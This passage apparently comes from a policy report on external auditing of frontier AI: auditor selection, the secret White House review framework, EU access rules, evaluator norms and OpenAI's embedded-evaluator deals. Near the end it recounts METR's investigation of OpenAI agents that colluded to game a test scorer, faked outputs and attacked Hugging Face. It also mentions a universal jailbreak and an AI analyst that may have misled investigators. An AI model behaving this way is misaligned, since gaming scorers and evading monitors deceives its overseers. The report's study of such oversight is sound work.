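The best number also depends on how much harm a missed flaw and a leak would each do, and those amounts may be very different. If missing the flaw is ten times as bad as a leak, the best number is 12. If a leak is worse, the best number is below eight.

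The result changes a lot if the auditors share a method. Suppose they all use a technique that can detect only half of all flaws, and each auditor finds 80% of those. Each still finds 40% of all flaws, but two together find 48%, and adding more auditors can't raise the total above 50%. The chance of a leak keeps rising, because each new auditor is another person who knows the secret.

Auditors who share a funder can all soften the same bad finding, even if their methods are independent. Suppose ten auditors depend on one funder, and one time in five its displeasure leads all of them to soften a bad finding. Readers then learn of the flaw at most 80% of the time.

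| Auditors on the list | Chance that readers learn of the flaw | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| One | 40% | 1% |
| Five, independent | 92% | 5% |
| Ten, independent | 99% | 10% |
| Ten, same method | 50% | 10% |
| Ten, same funder | 80% | 10% |
| Five with the same method, plus one weaker auditor with another method | 70% | 6% |
| Four, two with each of two methods that detect different flaws | 96% | 4% |

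The weaker auditor in the table finds 40% of the flaws that the others can't detect and none of the rest. That is only 20% of all flaws, half of what each of the others finds, but it raises the total found from 50% to 70%. A sixth auditor using the usual method would add almost nothing. So whoever runs the list should consider what an applicant would add to the auditors already on it, as well as how good the applicant is.

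The order of the rows is more useful than the figures, because nobody knows the real probabilities and leaks may not be independent. If all ten auditors work on one secure machine, for example, they share much of the risk of a break-in, so the 10% figure would be too high.

### Who should decide

A developer knows what its secrets are and can admit an auditor within days. But it also wants a favourable verdict, and even if every auditor is honest, it can choose the ones whose methods are least likely to find problems. Stein and colleagues add that the auditors it chooses may be lenient in the hope of further work.

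Governments can pass laws that force a developer to give access to its models, and their staff can see secret intelligence about threats. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists the ability to draw on national-security knowledge as a particular advantage of state-backed testers. But governments also buy AI, want their own country's companies to win, and may want a dangerous capability for themselves. In April 2026 Transformer relayed a report that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, even though the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. In June the president put the NSA's director in charge of deciding which models are powerful enough for government review. The NSA has its own interests in the models it judges, though this doesn't show that it has judged any of them badly.

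An independent body, such as a charity or a professional association, has neither of these conflicts, but it needs money and expert members. If developers fund it, it has a reason to please them. If auditors run it, they have a reason to keep the list short, because each auditor they add is a competitor. In a field this small, the people qualified to judge an auditor have often worked with that auditor or applied for the same grants.

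Since all three have conflicts of interest, dividing the decision probably helps more than looking for a neutral party. An independent body could check applicants against published criteria, a regulator could pick auditors from those who pass, and the developer could object on stated grounds within a fixed time. This would let the developer keep out a rival's consultant without letting it pick the auditor least likely to find a flaw.

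### Which audits public bodies should run

Stein and colleagues examined nine existing auditing regimes, including those for aircraft safety, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, company accounts and radio devices. They scored each industry on how uncertain and severe its risks are, how hard it is to verify a company's claims, how sensitive the necessary information is, and how few companies dominate the market. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves in industries with high scores, such as nuclear power and aviation, while private auditors did most of the auditing in those with low scores, such as radio devices.

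They turn this pattern into three steps:

1. Ask whether the audit is critical, meaning that the risks are serious or poorly understood, the claims are hard to check, or the information is sensitive. If so, a public body or an auditor it appoints should do the work.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. If there are many audits to do and they don't need sensitive information, private auditors may suit better.
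3. Choose the type of auditor whose strengths match the answers.

For advanced AI, they conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in grey-box and white-box tests for critical risks, such as threats to national security. A private market under public oversight could handle most reviews of governance and security, along with standardised black-box tests. They estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the United States would need hundreds of auditing staff, with up to a dozen gathering evidence about a single threat. They scaled this estimate to a US industry worth $25 billion in 2024, so it is probably too low now.

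The case studies support these conclusions less than they seem to. Stein and colleagues assumed that a regime is effective when its auditors suit the conditions of its industry, and did not measure how well any of the nine regimes works. The pattern therefore mostly describes what governments do. Some of the measures are also crude, such as using the number of news search results to measure public concern.

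The recommendation still seems sensible for white-box audits, where a leak would do the most damage and the developer's choice of auditor matters most. It is less convincing if the public body lacks skilled staff or can't insist on access.

### Developers' testers and government institutes

Most outside testing of unreleased models, including testing by governments, still depends on the developer's invitation. OpenAI and other companies let AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before release, but Transformer pointed out in April 2026 that the companies were not obliged to act on the results.

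Even the most widely approved auditor needs a right to see the version of a model that customers will use, because an invitation to test does not guarantee this. AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak (a method that gets past a model's safeguards for a whole class of forbidden requests) for GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. AISI could not properly test the final version before the release, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

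In June the US government began to influence these lists too. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI, under pressure from the Trump administration, first released GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. OpenAI said it did not believe such a process should become "the long-term default".

### The White House review framework

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump's executive order of June 2, gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review with two parts. The first is a series of classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, which the NSA's director uses to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The second is a framework under which a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing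 it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order does not authorise mandatory licences for AI models.

The trusted partners on the approved list are early customers rather than auditors. They get the model mainly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, and nobody has asked them to check the developer's claims. Under the order, the government is therefore the only outside tester.

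The White House finished the framework by its August 1 deadline. It would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. On August 4 officials briefed a small group of companies. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those that may see the details. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy, who said it covers the top products of American developers and exempts models with published weights.

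The secrecy drew objections from across the political spectrum. People in the industry told Semafor that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a review they know little about. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the process a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". In September more than two dozen groups, from Americans for Prosperity to Public Citizen, asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy could entrench the most powerful companies and leave open-source developers uninformed (Gold 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Stan (2026) makes the same point in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

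The release of GPT-5.6 lends some support to Thierer's phrase, which may sound exaggerated for a voluntary scheme. OpenAI released the model before the framework existed, and accepted limits it disliked because the administration pressed for them. A company that expects similar pressure may not feel free to decline a review.

The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers who knew them could train their models to pass. Keeping the threshold secret is also defensible, because a developer could aim just below it. But those reasons don't apply to the criteria for choosing partners, the length of the review or the appeals process, if there is one. An attacker would learn almost nothing from these if they were published. The White House did not respond when Semafor asked for its reasons.

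The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued four agencies on September 1 to obtain the framework, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies, according to the group's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government soon handed over 132 pages, which Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged to reveal the framework only "very partly". The framework was still unpublished on October 13, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If so, AISI could lose access to the models it most needs to test.

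### Evaluators and experts in the European Union

Under the code of practice, one of two systems the EU uses, the developer chooses the evaluators but has to follow a public standard. To qualify, evaluators must have expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models and suitable security protocols, and must agree to protect commercial secrets.

Developers who sign the code commit to using such evaluators. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, describes two exemptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The think tank interface had wanted only the second exemption, and only after a four-week search. It also proposed that the EU's AI Office accredit evaluators so that developers would know which ones to trust. The exemption for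 similar models saves repeated work on small updates, but it relies on the developer's own comparison, and an outside evaluator might have found that the models differ.

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance when the developer's documents are not enough to show it, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations.

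The Commission's detailed rules give it unusually strong powers of access. It can ask for access to the weights, the source code and the machines that run the model, even beyond what the developer's employees can see. It can also require the developer to switch off logging that would show what the evaluators are doing, which makes it harder for the developer to prepare answers or guess the findings.

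The Commission may publicly invite applications and keep a standing list of approved experts, from which it can choose without a new competition. The developer may submit reasoned objections to an expert but has no veto. The Commission can end the appointment if the objections "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert doesn't meet the criteria, if the expert's independence comes into serious doubt, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information.

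The Commission can also appoint members of its scientific panel directly. In June 2026 it named 60 people to this panel for two-year terms (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). During their term, members can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one, and they must declare their interests publicly (Agence Europe, *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*). This is stricter than the rule for other experts, and it may keep out people who test models for a living.

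According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the rules only came into force on August 10, 2026. They are meant for investigations, so a developer may never deal with one of these experts if the AI Office is satisfied with its paperwork and its model raises no concerns.

### Vetted researchers as a comparison

The EU already has an open application system for a related kind of access. Under Article 40 of its Digital Services Act, researchers can apply for non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society, such as the spread of illegal content. The detailed rules took effect on October 29, 2025.

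The researchers apply to a national regulator, usually the one in the country where the platform has its EU base. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, and show that their project needs the data and that they can keep the data secure. They must also promise to publish the results free of charge. If they qualify, the regulator tells the platform to provide access. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, by arguing that it doesn't have the data or that sharing them would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. It must then suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides.

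AI audits could copy several features of this system. The company doesn't choose who studies it, and it can object only on a few grounds and by a deadline. Approval covers one project, so a researcher doesn't gain permanent access to everything. A critic of the company can qualify on the same terms as anyone else.

Other features would transfer less well. Commercial auditors wouldn't count as research organisations. A duty to publish suits studies of social media better than audits that find ways to make a model design a weapon. Reviewing each project separately would be slow for an auditor who has three weeks before a release. A legal right to access also doesn't guarantee that companies will cooperate. In December 2025 the Commission fined the platform X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

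### Critics, small groups and safe harbours

Whoever controls a closed list can leave out the people most likely to embarrass them, even without acting in bad faith. A small group may be unable to afford the necessary security, and a new one can't show experience of frontier audits because it needs access to get any. Over time the list may fill up with organisations that trained the same people, use the same tests and rely on the same few funders.

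The illustration suggests that this makes audits less accurate as well as less fair, since a weaker auditor with a different method added far more than another auditor of the usual kind. But that result depends on the new auditor checking for things the others don't. A group can criticise a company loudly and still run the same tests as everyone else. Each addition to the list also brings some risk of a leak.

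The people who run a list could reduce the problem without opening the list to everyone. They could publish the criteria, give written reasons for refusals, allow appeals, and make every place expire after a few years. They could also lend small groups a secure room, or admit newcomers to grey-box work first and extend their access if that goes well.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI companies should offer safe harbours for good-faith research, which would also help researchers who are on no approved list. A company's terms of use often forbid what safety researchers have to do, such as trying to make a model produce dangerous instructions, so they risk a lawsuit or a closed account. Under a legal safe harbour, the company promises not to sue researchers who follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend their accounts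 for the research, and an independent party or an appeals process settles who qualifies.

This seems worth doing whatever happens to the approved lists, because it places little burden on a developer and reveals none of its secrets. Someone still has to distinguish researchers from attackers, whose prompts can look identical, and a company that decides alone can exclude its critics again.

Safe harbours also cover only what the public can already use. They would not have given a critic any access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to organisations it had chosen.

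## Social norms and agreed terms: what auditors and developers owe each other

Once a developer gives an auditor access, the two still have to agree on what the auditor will examine, which employees it will talk to and what it will publish. The EU's rules cover some of these points for official investigations, but elsewhere the two sides mostly negotiate. Some experts told Reuters that without legislation or agreed standards, the companies that build the most powerful models could dictate how outsiders examine them. For now, the main limits on the companies are norms, most of which are no more than a year old.

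### How norms bind without a law

A norm constrains a company when breaking it would hurt the company more than keeping it. Much of that harm is to the company's reputation. If a developer censors one auditor, readers may trust the next favourable report less, and good auditors may refuse to work with the developer. Other developers are unlikely to let an auditor who has leaked a secret into their offices. Both penalties depend on other people finding out about the breach and agreeing that it was one.

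A published standard makes it easier for auditors and developers to agree on terms, and it gives outsiders a list to compare an arrangement with. Without a standard, a developer can describe almost any arrangement as deep access, and nobody can show that it broke a promise.

Contract terms can also become customary as auditors copy one another. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes the company's contracts with outside testers, which required them to submit publications to OpenAI for written approval. The contracts treated the outputs of unreleased models and "the terms and conditions of this Agreement" as confidential, so a tester needed permission even to explain the limits on its work.

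A few months later, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* opened with a "redaction summary statement". METR had studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, and it stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. METR included almost the same sentence in its August report about OpenAI. By November, Apollo Research and Transluce had both obtained a right to tell readers how redactions affected their findings, although no law required either METR's statements or these rights.

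Auditors' and developers' promises differ in legal force. An auditor signs a non-disclosure agreement, and the developer can sue if the auditor breaks it. If a chief executive promises access on social media, auditors have little basis for suing if the company doesn't provide it. The promise becomes enforceable once it is in a contract, but by then the company's lawyers have had a chance to narrow it.

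### What evaluators and developers have proposed

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of outside evaluators. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. In December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist of "minimum operating conditions" for independent evaluations. Evaluators can use it to report the conditions they worked under, as Transluce plans to do for its work at OpenAI. The Forum also names METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio as early adopters.

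The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 18, 2026 is more ambitious, and makes five demands of the developers:

1. **Independence.** Evaluators should have no significant ties to the company, and should disclose and reduce any remaining conflicts of interest.
2. **Several evaluators.** Companies should admit organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree with each other or with company staff.
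3. **Transparency.** Evaluators should be free to publish their methods, findings, access and terms. They should also be able to reach the company's board without going through its managers.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** A company should not punish an evaluator for an unflattering conclusion, for instance by suing, and evaluators need funding that would survive one.
5. **Access.** Evaluators should see what the company's own senior staff see when they assess similar risks, and should be able to talk to employees one to one.

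The signatories would let a developer redact a report for a limited time to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. "Intellectual property" alone could cover most of what an auditor learns about training, so without the time limit a developer could keep a finding secret indefinitely by calling it proprietary.

People from organisations that do this kind of work, including METR and Transluce, signed the letter, and they would benefit if companies agreed to it. Academics with no obvious stake in evaluation contracts, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, also signed.

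Bak-Coleman (2026) gives the most detailed criticism of AEF-1 in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. He thinks the standard makes captured evaluations look independent. He says its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Evaluators must disclose ownership by a competitor, but AEF-1 doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. Donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his made-up example, a man leaves the AI company he founded with his sister, gives her his shares, and sets up an evaluation group with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, she offers him a job at four times his salary.

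The Forum could close most of these gaps with stricter rules on disclosure and recusal. It would have much more trouble with another of Bak-Coleman's objections, that developers can use the prospect of future access to influence a current evaluation. The letter's demand for protection from retaliation addresses this in principle, but a developer can always give another reason for not renewing an invitation.

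Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators organise their work around specific claims. The developer states what it believes about a model's safety, and the evaluator tries to verify or refute it and publishes the result. This makes it harder for the developer to dismiss a bad finding as irrelevant, but it also lets the developer narrow the evaluation by making narrow claims. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if the findings carry little weight in the company's decisions. A company could still ignore the findings of an evaluator who has full access and publication rights.

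Apollo Research's published norms commit it to recusing staff with a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation, sharing sensitive information with as few people as practical, and refusing work that would misrepresent its results. These rules are sensible, but Apollo enforces them itself.

Developers describe a more modest role for outside assessors. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for frontier model developers, described how its members use third-party assessments "where appropriate". Outsiders can confirm a company's safety claims, add an independent method, or supply missing expertise. They complement the company's own teams, which first assess what a model can do and then whether the safeguards are adequate. On this view, outside assessment mainly supports the developer's internal process, whereas the letter's signatories want something closer to a check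 on the developer.

### From the September pledges to contracts

On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Dario Amodei of Anthropic had already made a similar pledge. The Forum's letter also cites posts by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft in support of embedding outside organisations.

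Turning the pledges into contracts was harder, particularly on publication. According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), both companies had promised evaluators editorial freedom but still wanted strict control over publications as of October 5. One of Reuters' two sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8.

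According to Stan, the companies described different policies in their replies. Anthropic lets evaluators it already knows choose their own methods and publish what they find. It can review reports from new firms, which need its approval until they are familiar with the models. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports. It usually cuts confidential details, and evaluators may tell readers if the cuts were large. This is a real change from its 2025 contracts, which required written approval.

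Anthropic's reason is partly sound, since a newcomer could misread an unfamiliar system and publish a false alarm. But a developer doesn't need the right to block a report in order to correct its mistakes. The policy also gives new evaluators a reason to be agreeable until they qualify as experienced.

Practice seems to vary widely. Stan also cites a contract seen by Reuters, according to which developers who already use it let evaluators publish confidential details without consent. If that's accurate, some evaluators already had better terms than those being negotiated in October.

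Developers give trade secrets as the main reason for redaction. They also cite accuracy. In 2025 OpenAI said it reviewed publications for factual errors as well as confidentiality. Some secrets, such as a working method for getting around a model's safeguards, are also dangerous to people outside the company, and few auditors would want to publish them.

The argument for company observers, one of the measures under discussion in October, is that they can stop a leak before information leaves the company. But observers would also learn which questions the auditor is asking, and employees are less likely to admit to a problem in front of a colleague from the legal department. A developer could get some of the same protection by logging which files an auditor opens while leaving conversations private. The Forum's demand for one-to-one conversations seems to rule out observers in interviews,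 though not elsewhere.

The proposed ban on working inside two developers at once has a stronger justification, but its effect depends largely on whether it applies to individuals or whole organisations. METR's exercise in February and March 2026 covered four developers in one month. An organisation-wide ban might have prevented that exercise, and would rule out many direct comparisons between companies. Applying the ban only to individuals would still protect most of the same secrets, provided the auditor kept its teams apart.

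In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. The Next Web reported that Anthropic is paying Faculty and said in the same announcement that this is not how such evaluations should work. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new firm, it would also have the right to approve Faculty's reports. This arrangement would fall short of the Forum's standard of full editorial control, even if the payment doesn't depend on the findings.

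OpenAI followed on November 16, announcing agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce that it presented as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this plausible but noticed that the company did not mention Altman's September pledge, which he considers much stronger. He praised the choice of evaluators and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to let them in.

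### OpenAI's four agreements

A six-person team from Apollo will spend four months assessing the four claims about subversion described earlier. The team plans two public reports, one on whether training rewarded subversion and one on evaluations, internal use and whether monitors could detect subversive reasoning. For the first stage, OpenAI agreed to provide selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of changes made during training, monitoring systems, and researchers who can explain them.

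OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them. It calls such rights "meta-transparency" and considers them an essential part of the pilot.

A more unusual rule bars Apollo from publishing something it learned in a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo could look for a gap in the monitor's logs and publish if it finds one. If the logs are outside its scope, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm what the engineer said. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

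This has an honest purpose, because employees can be wrong and a casual remark is poor evidence. But the developer decides whether the remark counts, and it has the least reason to confirm the most damaging remarks. If only a few employees knew, a public refusal might also help managers work out who talked. That risk must worry staff more since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, at least one of them after a dispute about his communication with METR.

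NPR reported that Apollo also has to involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts the team but is not on a pre-approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees help assessors find blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

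Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable" to that of employees. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve the individual Transluce staff members and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

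Transluce has editorial control over its report, subject to redactions, but it may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is serious because much of the case for embedding evaluators is that the worst risks may arise before a release. Transluce has access to at least one internal-only model. If that model behaved much worse than the public ones, Transluce could not publish the result, but somebody other than management would know, because the full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

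METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks). METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample the relevant checkpoints and examine training records. It also sets its own priorities within the agreed run, which gives it more room to follow up on surprises than a fixed list of questions would. METR and OpenAI have also tentatively agreed that METR will test OpenAI's monitoring again.

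Goodfire, which studies the internals of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and by the definitions used here it is closer to contract work than to an audit. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the possibility of another offer creates a conflict of interest of the kind Bak-Coleman says AEF-1 misses.

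| Demand in the Forum's letter | OpenAI's published terms in November |
|---|---|
| Independent evaluators who control their reports | Transluce has editorial control subject to redaction and takes no fee; Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Several evaluators with different expertise | Four organisations with different subjects |
| Openness about access and terms | Apollo and Transluce can describe their limits |
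| Redaction only for a limited time and specific reasons | Apollo's terms exclude cuts made simply because a finding is unfavourable; Transluce's cover intellectual property and other non-public information |
| A direct line to the board | Transluce can go to the Safety and Security Committee |
| Protection from retaliation | Transluce can escalate disputes, but its published terms include no promise about lawsuits or funding |
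| Access like that of senior risk staff | Selected models, data and staff, with no internal Slack |

OpenAI came closest to the Forum's demands on the number of evaluators and openness about terms, which were relatively easy for it to meet, and stayed furthest from them on access. Its spokesperson told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. By then, AEF-1 was almost a year old and the Forum's letter was two months old. Although AEF-1 covers third-party evaluations in general, the letter dealt specifically with embedded evaluations, so OpenAI had proposals to accept or reject.

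Apollo has already used its right to complain in public. On December 4, early in the pilot, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said that the terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. The public might have heard none of this under contracts like those of 2025. So far, the criticism has not visibly widened Apollo's access.

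### Six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how much an auditor can find out under restrictive terms. It also shows the value of an audit card, a short summary of who did an audit and under what conditions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) contains enough information to fill in such a card. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), makes a related case for common reporting principles, so that people can interpret and compare results from different kinds of evaluators.

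| Item | Conditions of METR's investigation |
|---|---|
| Investigators | Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research |
| Payment | No fee, but about $400,000 of free model use |
| Time on site | Six days over three visits, from July 29 to August 16 |
| Scope | Seven agreed questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request |
| Evidence | More than 70,000 messages and files, about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, and conversations with nine researchers |
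| Not available | The main model involved, and direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure data |
| Control of the report | OpenAI could remove any non-public information, but METR could describe the scope and terms |

The incident began with a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of AI agents, each supposedly isolated, and had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store. They cooperated on ways to fool the test's automatic scorer, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. Many believed that the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, but OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

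METR's positive findings are the most secure. Some genuine messages and transcripts were enough to establish that agents cooperated and knew the attack was outside their assignment, and the investigators had thousands. They could also match a message on the board with the transcript of the agent that wrote it. OpenAI's redactions don't weaken these findings much, because readers still get the substance. METR's private report quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 quotations in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others.

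An auditor needs a nearly complete record to make claims about the whole incident. On its first two visits, METR worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. After METR noted this limitation in a draft, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler and broader search. This is an example of a norm working without legal force, since METR could tell readers that the evidence was incomplete and OpenAI chose to provide more.

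To check the new set, METR drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts behind them. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. By the formula used earlier for failure rates, even finding transcripts for all 100 messages would only rule out a missing share above about 3%, so "well over 95%" is about as strong a claim as a sample of that size allows. The sample came from records that OpenAI supplied. If someone had removed both an agent's messages and its transcript, this test would not have detected it, although replies from other agents might have revealed the gap. METR saw no sign of redaction in the transcripts.

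METR's conclusions about what did not happen are weaker. Agents had faked outputs in about 7% of the transcripts. The fakes METR found were small and obvious experiments, but a good fake would be hard to find. METR saw no agent succeed in rewriting its past transcript, but could not rule it out.

The investigators also had to rely on AI to read the evidence, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, made mistakes that the team took some time to catch, and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it played down a plainly deceptive attempt to insert malicious code. METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled it. The report's account of the agents' motives is therefore less certain than its account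 of what they did, and more access to OpenAI's offices would not have changed that.

Under the agreed scope, METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, whether the safeguards had worked, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. It also did not cover the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The report is therefore good evidence about what happened between July 7 and July 13, but it gives almost no evidence about whether it could happen again.

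According to The Decoder, METR had said that a thorough investigation would require, among other things, running every model involved to reproduce the behaviour, interviewing staff, and searching the training data for similar incidents. At OpenAI, METR got the interviews and a large set of transcripts, but it could not run the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and closed even to its own researchers.

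Employee-like access doesn't help auditors when employees have no access themselves. In this case, neither METR nor OpenAI's researchers could use the model. Locking it up was a reasonable precaution after it had attacked another company, but this also prevented experiments that might have explained the attack. A better norm for incidents might require the developer to preserve the model and let investigators test it in a secure environment, even when ordinary staff can't.

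### When a finding is costly

Keeping these norms costs a developer little when the auditor finds nothing serious. Suppose publication of a finding would cost the developer $C$ in lost sales, lawsuits or delays. If it suppresses the finding, outsiders notice with probability $q$, and the damage to its reputation is then $R$. A developer that cares only about these costs will allow publication if

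$$C < qR.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $R$ is 50. If the auditor can't mention redactions, outsiders might notice a suppressed finding 10% of the time ($q$ = 10%), so the developer would suppress any finding that would cost it more than 5 to publish. If the auditor can say that something important is missing, $q$ might rise to 80% and the threshold to 40. A finding that would cost 200, perhaps because it would delay a flagship model by months, stays hidden in both cases. The right to disclose redactions therefore helps most with moderately embarrassing findings and least with those that would hurt the developer most.

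A notice that a report has been redacted also has to be rare to be useful. Suppose 20 of 100 audits find a serious problem and the developer redacts the finding in half of those 20. Without notices, readers see 90 reports that look clean, 10 of which (11%) conceal a problem. If auditors attach a notice only to those 10, readers know which reports to distrust. But if harmless redactions put the same notice on 40 of the 80 reports with no serious problem, only 10 of the 50 reports with notices conceal anything. A developer could make the notices nearly meaningless by redacting heavily everywhere. Auditors can counter this by stating which conclusion each redaction affects, as Apollo's terms appear to allow.

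Auditors face a similar calculation, and METR was unusually open about it. METR wrote that it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this influenced judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its substantive conclusions, but readers can't tell how the report would have differed without that worry. METR took no fee for the work, so refusing payment evidently doesn't remove the pressure.

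Some signs suggest that norms can hold when findings are unwelcome. OpenAI let METR publish a detailed account of OpenAI's agents cheating, conspiring and attacking another company. In November METR reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development, and NPR says the report prompted concern and calls for new regulation.

Neither case is a very hard test. The Hugging Face attack was already public, so suppressing METR's report would have done little to protect OpenAI and would have looked bad. Anthropic's leaders had themselves called for slower development in September, so a report that alarmed people about the company's pace may have harmed it less than it would have harmed a rival. A harder test would be an auditor publishing, over the developer's objections, a seriously damaging finding that nobody outside knew about. No published case fits that description. Developers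 may have had few such findings to suppress, but if they had suppressed one, outsiders would probably not know.

The October dispute is a more discouraging sign. Both companies sought control over publication within weeks of promising to give it up, before any embedded evaluator had produced a damaging result under the new arrangements. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is also discouraging, because the public knows least about those models.

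An auditor who dislikes the terms can refuse to sign and say why. But OpenAI has four assessors and could continue the programme without one of them, so the Forum's demand for several evaluators may weaken each one's bargaining position even as it improves coverage. Evaluators would have more power if they all refused contracts without certain terms, such as the right to publish findings about internal models. AEF-1 could set those minimum terms, although the Forum's members compete for the same few invitations.

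## Licences for auditors

A developer can sue an auditor who breaks a confidentiality agreement, but it can't stop the auditor from working at another developer. If a developer dismisses an auditor unfairly, the auditor has nobody to appeal to. A licensing body could deal with both problems by hearing the auditor's side first and barring dishonest auditors from working anywhere. No such body exists yet for frontier AI, although California has passed two related laws and Congress has a bill before it.

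### What counts as a licence

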